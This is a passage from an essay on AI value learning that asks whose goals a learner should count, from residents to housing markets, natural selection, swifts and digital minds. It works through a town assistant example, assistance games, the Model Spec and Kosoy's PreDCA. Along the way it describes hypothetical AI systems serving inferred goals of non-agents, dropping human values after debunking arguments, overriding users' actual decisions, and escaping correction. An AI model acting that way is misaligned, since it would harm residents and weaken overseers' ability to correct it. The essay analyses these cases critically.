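Carlsmith does not recommend that view, and he leaves open how fragile value is. His essay is not about following evolution, but it helps show how to answer the accelerationists well. We do not have to insist that our descendants share our exact values. They might care about things we find strange and still live lives worth having, and those lives would give us reason to welcome them, however well or badly they captured energy.

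The worry about powerful systems also applies to a learner that confuses welfare with fitness. In ordinary life the two often rise together, since food, safety and friends tend to improve both. But a system that could change the whole environment might find ways to increase the number of descendants while making everyone miserable.

### Evolution as evidence about people

A value learner can use evolutionary theory without adopting any goal attributed to evolution. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley mostly uses the theory as evidence, and avoids Hume's is-ought problem by asking only what people's moral intuitions are and why they have them. Words like "should" in the proposal often mean only that people tend to judge this way.

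A learner can treat evolution as evidence of what people want or as a source of aims to pursue, and the two lead to different behaviour when someone's wishes differ from what selection has favoured. Because selection has favoured people who want children, a learner might guess that a new user wants some. If she says she doesn't, and lives accordingly, a learner that treats evolution as evidence will drop the guess, while one that treats descendants as the aim will try to change her mind.

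Dearnaley gives the example of a taste for sugar that gives people diabetes, and expects future AI systems to ask whether they should respect it. He says evolutionary theory does not settle this, so he would have the systems discuss with people what those people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. When little is at stake, societies usually let people do as they like. His answer depends on what people would want rather than on what would maximise their fitness.

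The two uses are harder to separate when we decide whose goals deserve weight. Dearnaley argues that moral weight evolved as a strategy for cooperating with other living things whose goals we cannot simply choose. On this account, an AI system is more like a beaver's dam, a tool that exists for its makers' benefit, so giving it moral weight would be "maladaptive" whether or not it can really suffer. A human mind copied into a computer would deserve moral weight, because evolution shaped its motives.

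Dearnaley presents this as practical advice, not as a moral claim. The worry is reasonable, because granting rights to a powerful system that is not yet safe could prevent people from correcting it. But that worry depends on people wanting to survive, not on a theory of why moral weight evolved. Such a theory might explain why people care about some beings and not others, but someone who learned that an AI system was in agony could still think its agony mattered.

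The evidence on human nature is also mixed. Dearnaley thinks people's evolved sense of fairness covers every member of their society, which in a world of global trade means everyone. A commenter objects that evolution is at least as likely to have made people tribal, and that concern for all humanity came late. Both may be right, so a builder who wants a system to be fair to foreigners has to choose that goal rather than rely on biology to settle it.

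### When an evolutionary origin counts against a value

Evolution can also be a reason to doubt what people value. In an example from Dale and Saad, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill, because it gave us values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

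Some philosophers use such arguments against particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals, while others use them against morality as a whole. If the broadest version is right, we have no values we could confidently give to an AI system. Dale and Saad think the broad versions are probably the least plausible, since rejecting the argument may be more sensible than giving up so many beliefs. Another response is to deny that moral truths exist independently of our attitudes, though Dale and Saad doubt that this avoids every difficulty.

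Dale and Saad reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Dearnaley about AI systems. If people turn out to be biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation available to our ancestors, Dearnaley would treat that history as a guide to whom we should include. Dale and Saad think it might instead discredit excluding digital minds, since the bias would not come from any insight into whether they matter. Their inference is stronger, because a history of useful alliances is no evidence about who can be harmed. But discrediting the bias would not show that digital minds matter.

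A value learner that applies debunking arguments carelessly could be dangerous. Dale and Saad imagine a system that learns to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice grew out of tribal loyalty. The system might then reject everything else with the same origin, including the importance of friends and family. Inverse reinforcement learning would not prevent this by itself, because a system could learn people's values correctly and then abandon them after encountering such an argument. There is also no large, uncontroversial set of good responses to learn from, because the experts disagree.

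Dale and Saad would therefore rather have systems change their values too little in response to these arguments than too much, and they want the systems to let people correct them. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. One could test the parliament by giving its members invented evidence that the human belief that early death is bad is merely a product of evolution, then asking them to vote on killing someone in return for a slightly larger budget. If the parliament required unanimity, it would pass the test if at least one member voted against the killing.

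## Rules for keeping non-agents out of value learning

A designer who rejects step 3 still needs a rule to exclude rivers and markets from value learning. There are at least five such rules, but each would also exclude something that arguably belongs.

Suppose a town has 5,000 residents, 1,000 of them children. The council buys an AI assistant and asks it to improve the town. The assistant can see prices, voting records and household behaviour, such as shopping, heating and bus journeys. House prices have risen in nine of the last ten years. In a referendum, residents voted 900 to 700 to stop a retail park outside the town from expanding, to protect the high street. But residents of the streets that voted most heavily against the expansion spend three times as much at the retail park as on the high street.

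Without a rule to exclude non-agents, the assistant could fit the choice formula to house prices and infer that the housing market prefers rising prices by ln(9/1) ≈ 2.2, a stronger preference than the tea drinker's for tea. It could then act on that preference by advising the council to refuse permission for new homes. It could also try to raise the fast-food chain's revenue, or conclude from the number of families in town that something wants more descendants.

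### Naming the principals in advance

The most direct rule is to tell the learner who its principals are, that is, whose wishes it must serve. Assistance games do this. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced them in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In these games, a human and a robot share one reward function, but only the human knows it, so the robot starts with several guesses and revises them as it watches the human.

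Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the council would welcome a covered market, making it worth 10, and a 40 per cent chance that the council would hate it, making it worth −20. Building it straight away has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If asking reduces the value by 1, asking first and building only after a yes is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. The assistant therefore has a reason to ask the council. Its designers have already specified whose reward function it is trying to learn, so it has no reason to look for preferences in house prices.

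This prevents the assistant from mistaking a process for a principal, but it can still mistake a process's goal for the principal's, as with the cashier who offered larger drinks. Many councillors may also own homes and want prices to rise. The assistant would then learn from the council the same goal it might have attributed to the market, and that goal would have the council's authority. LaCroix points out that a system can be transparent and perform almost perfectly but still be misaligned because it serves some people at the expense of others. In predictive policing, for example, the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct the system.

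### Whom developers tell their models to serve

AI developers already name principals. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that in the October 2026 version, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A housing market has no place in this chain of command, and a fast-food company can join it only by becoming a developer or a user, not because a model inferred that the company has goals.

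OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the October version, describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging moral questions for a great many people.

According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models still need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. But the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the new Spec warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. A model can suggest that a user might regret an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as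 a decision the user has already made.

The town's assistant would need this advice because the residents vote for the high street but shop at the retail park. Schrage (2026) argues in *Whose Ally Is Your Agent* that an assistant that books an impulsive meeting has allied itself with the user's impulsive self against the strategic one. Even with the residents named as its principals, the town's assistant would not know whether to follow their votes or their shopping. It could show them the conflict and let them decide, perhaps by publishing the spending figures before the next referendum.

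Under the Spec, models should also consider the circumstances of people affected by their work, so residents would count even if only the council could give instructions. How far this protects them is less clear. Mowshowitz notes that users can now explicitly override a principle about controlling side effects, though according to Claude Opus, an AI model he consulted, this changes little in practice. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also names Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude, and users as principals. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules.

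### Starting from humankind

A system can know whom it serves and still understand them too narrowly. In *Ant Aligned Humans*, Conitzer imagines people who live to serve ant colonies. They spear an anteater and feel deeply satisfied. When the ants later start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason, the people are unsure whether to respond, and they carry on with their usual tasks, which they do well.

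Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, proposed in 2004, goes to the other extreme. An AI system would predict what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It would then act where those wishes agreed. The calculation starts only from human minds, so markets and natural selection could influence it only through people. A version for the town would include the 2,400 adults who did not vote. It would also have to predict whether residents would still drive to the retail park if they knew the high street would close as a result.

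Nobody knows how to make such predictions reliably, so the proposal describes an aim more than a method. It also gives animals no direct say. Yudkowsky answers that the result will reflect animals' interests if better-informed people would want them to count. This is reasonable if reflection makes people kinder, but it makes the animals' treatment depend on that. Some accelerationists might also still want to follow the "will of the universe" after long reflection.

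### Finding the user by calculation

In 2022 the researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed that an AI system could find its own principal. The proposal, PreDCA, is short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. It first scores how well each program running in the world fits a goal U:

score = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well at U) − K(U)

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of the goal. Suppose a commuter chooses between two buses on 20 mornings and always takes the one that will reach her office sooner. A random policy would match all her choices about once in a million (2²⁰) times, so the first term is 20. If "get to work quickly" takes 12 bits to describe, her score for that goal is 8. A goal that listed her 20 choices would take about 20 bits to describe and score roughly zero.

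The AI system then looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. For the town's assistant, these include the councillors who bought it, the engineers who built it and even the engineers' grandparents. The system has to work out which precursors are human, and Kosoy suggests identifying the user as the nearest one, roughly the agent that exchanges information with the system soonest. The system then serves the goals the user had just before it existed, so it cannot gain by changing the user's goals later.

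The penalty for complicated goals may be too weak. The goal "act exactly as this brain would" scores higher with each further choice the commuter makes, while its description stays the same length. Her real goals score lower because she sometimes fails at them. A human brain takes a great many bits to describe, but a policy covers every situation she might face, so the gains may still exceed the penalty. The problem arises much sooner for simple machines. If a traffic light's timetable takes 50 bits to describe, then after 1,000 changes that could each have gone either way, the goal of keeping to that timetable scores 1,000 minus 50, or 950.

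Requiring an agent to be a precursor does not exclude processes either, since the assistant would not exist if natural selection had gone differently. In Kosoy's outline, the assistant should discard any hypothesis about the world in which one of its precursors is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. This is meant to reject hypotheses in which something hostile is simulating the assistant's world. But if natural selection scored as an agent, the assistant could discard the true account of its origins. Kosoy wanted a classifier to mark non-human agents in the assistant's ordinary past as irrelevant, but had no concrete plan for building one.

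*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* adds that the method does not actually detect which programs are running. For example, one program might search for a proof that a mathematical system is consistent, while another searches for a contradiction in it. If one succeeds, the other must fail, so a world that contains only one of them still holds information about the other's result, and the method could report both as running. The critique also expresses doubt that a model of human thought could be precise enough to separate real users from hostile imitations. It warns that the system might lock in quirks of present-day civilisation along with people's considered values.

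A mistake about the user would be hard to undo because, as Kosoy acknowledges, once the system was confident it had found the right people, it would defer to them only as far as their inferred goals required. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* still calls the proposal probably the most serious attempt to make something like coherent extrapolated volition workable. Kosoy now favours another proposal, computational superimitation, and wants its theory developed much further before anyone builds a powerful system on it.

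### Letting the learner answer "no goal here"

Under another rule, the learner compares every goal with a description of the system as a device, as Orseau and colleagues did, and attributes the goal only when it predicts the system's behavior clearly better. This would usually exclude the housing market. When mortgage rates rise, "the market wants higher prices" predicts that prices will keep climbing, while "each house goes to the highest bidder" predicts that prices will weaken because bidders can borrow less.

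Whether the learner concludes that something is an agent depends on how common it assumes agents to be. A prior of 50 per cent is far too high for an assistant that monitors thousands of prices, meters and traffic counts. Even the path of the triangle that went straight to a balloon favoured the agent description by only about 1,000 to 1. If only one in 1,000 of the things the assistant monitors is an agent, evidence that strong raises the chance of agency to only about 50 per cent.

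Requiring stronger evidence of goals would exclude some people. A retired man who takes the same bus to the same café every morning is as predictable from that routine as from any goal, and somebody who pays in cash and rarely goes out leaves hardly any record. The designers could exempt known people from the comparison, but that would mean naming some of the parties in advance. The fast-food chain would probably still pass, because it responds to many different circumstances.

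### Requiring the system itself to adapt

A designer could instead leave the creation process out of Kenton and colleagues' test, so that the system itself has to adapt to pass. If the council closes a bridge for repairs, commuters pass because they find another way to work, while the traffic lights fail because they keep to their timetable. Natural selection would also fail, but the housing market might still pass, as the tin market might, because the assistant sees prices and not the individual offers behind them.

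It is also hard to decide what counts as the same system. A population of bacteria adapts as new members replace old ones, and some companies change course only when they replace their managers. The rule could distinguish the two because the company's owners foresee what new managers will do, but it would then have to require foresight.

Babies may be more likely to pass this rule than the comparison with a goal-free description. Psychologists found in 1980 that babies less than three days old would change the rhythm of their sucking to hear their mother's voice. An assistant with only shopping and heating data could not detect this. The rule would also exclude an AI system that no longer learns, whether or not it has interests.

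### Counting groups through their members

If groups count only through their members, the fast-food chain gets no weight beyond that of the people who own it, work for it or eat there. A resident who also sits on the council, owns shares in the chain and sings in a choir counts once instead of four times.

Under the rule, the assistant also replaces "The town wants to protect the high street" with the referendum figures: 900 adults in favour, 700 against, 2,400 who did not vote, and 1,000 children who could not.

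But a group's commitments may outlast its members. Suppose the council promised ten years ago to keep the library open until 2040, and none of the present councillors voted for it. Their wishes alone don't give the promise any force, but if List and Pettit are right, the council can still have a commitment of its own. The interests of residents who have relied on the promise are probably reason enough to keep it, but this reasoning works less well for a wildlife trust, whose members are people and whose purpose is to protect animals.

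The rule also does not specify which members count. An assistant that replaced natural selection with the organisms subject to it would have to consider 5,000 residents and an enormous number of bacteria.

### Requiring a moral reason first

The last rule is to count only the goals of moral patients, which is the narrower version of step 3. It would exclude the housing market, natural selection and, on most views, the fast-food chain.

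Somebody has to choose the criterion for being a moral patient, and a bad choice could exclude a whole class of beings without any sign of the mistake in the data. The criterion does not determine which of a person's wishes deserve weight. A resident might, out of spite, want the council to refuse a neighbour's extension, and his capacity to suffer is no reason to grant that wish. Nor does the criterion determine who should make decisions, since a baby's interests matter even though a baby should not run the planning department.

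Even if the council agrees about who matters, it may disagree about how to balance their interests. Korinek and Balwit accept that no system can weigh everyone's welfare ideally, and propose aligning AI with a partial ranking of outcomes that society can establish. The assistant could repair a dangerous crossing that everybody wants fixed, and leave the retail park to a vote.

### Who gets a say in the town

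This table applies each rule on its own, assuming the council is the only named principal and sentience is the moral criterion.

| | Named principal | Goal beats a goal-free description | Adapts by itself | Groups only through members | Moral reason first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult resident | Through the council | Yes, with a varied record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newborn baby | Through the council | Probably not | Yes, in a suitable experiment | Yes | Yes |
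| Swift nesting under a roof | Through the council | Probably | Yes | Unsettled | Almost certainly |
| Future resident | Through the council | No record to test | No record to test | Unsettled | Yes, if the rule covers people not yet born |
| Council | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through its members | No |
| Fast-food chain | No | Probably | Yes | Through its members | Probably not |
| Housing market | No | No | Possibly, if only prices are visible | Through buyers and sellers | No |
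| Natural selection | No | No | No | Unsettled | No |

The fast-food chain passes the two tests of behaviour, and the tests cannot be applied to future residents, so they are poorly suited to deciding whose interests count. They are more useful for interpreting the behaviour of someone whose interests are already known to count, such as whether a resident keeps her heating low because she likes a cool house or because she cannot afford the bill. If she turned it up after energy prices fell, cost was probably part of the reason.

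### The cost of shutting someone out

Wrongly excluding a being can be worse than wrongly including a process, and harder to notice. If the assistant serves the housing market, which would lose nothing by being left out, young families who cannot find a home can complain to the council. If it ignores the swifts, builders may seal up their nests, and the swifts cannot complain.

That is a good reason to be more cautious about excluding animals than about excluding markets. But giving some weight to everything that might conceivably matter would bring back the problem of the sand, which could outweigh people through its quantity. The council could instead protect doubtful cases when doing so causes little disruption. Waiting until the swifts leave in August would delay the roof repairs by a few weeks, and the council would not have to decide how many swifts are worth one resident.

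Future residents need a different kind of protection, because they have no behaviour to learn from. A flood wall that lasts a hundred years will mostly protect people who are not yet born. The assistant cannot infer what they would pay for it, but it can reasonably assume that they will want dry houses. Parents can usually speak for babies, although the council may need to step in when a parent neglects a child.

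Leaving out a group agent is less serious as long as its members still count, with exceptions for promises such as the one about the library. AI systems are harder to judge because models have learned from human writing how people express wishes, so a model saying it wants something is weak evidence that it has interests. Even if some models have interests, it is unclear how to count those models. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* notes that Kosoy's framework does not define how many instances of a program are running, so the framework could not determine whether 1,000 copies of a chatbot should count as one party or 1,000.

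People can also appoint someone to speak for a thing without attributing goals to it. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, in a settlement with Māori who regard the river as an ancestor. Parliament created an office for two people to act on the river's behalf, one nominated by the government and one by the Māori groups with interests in the river. It did not try to infer the river's wishes from the way it flows. An assistant working there should ask these two representatives.
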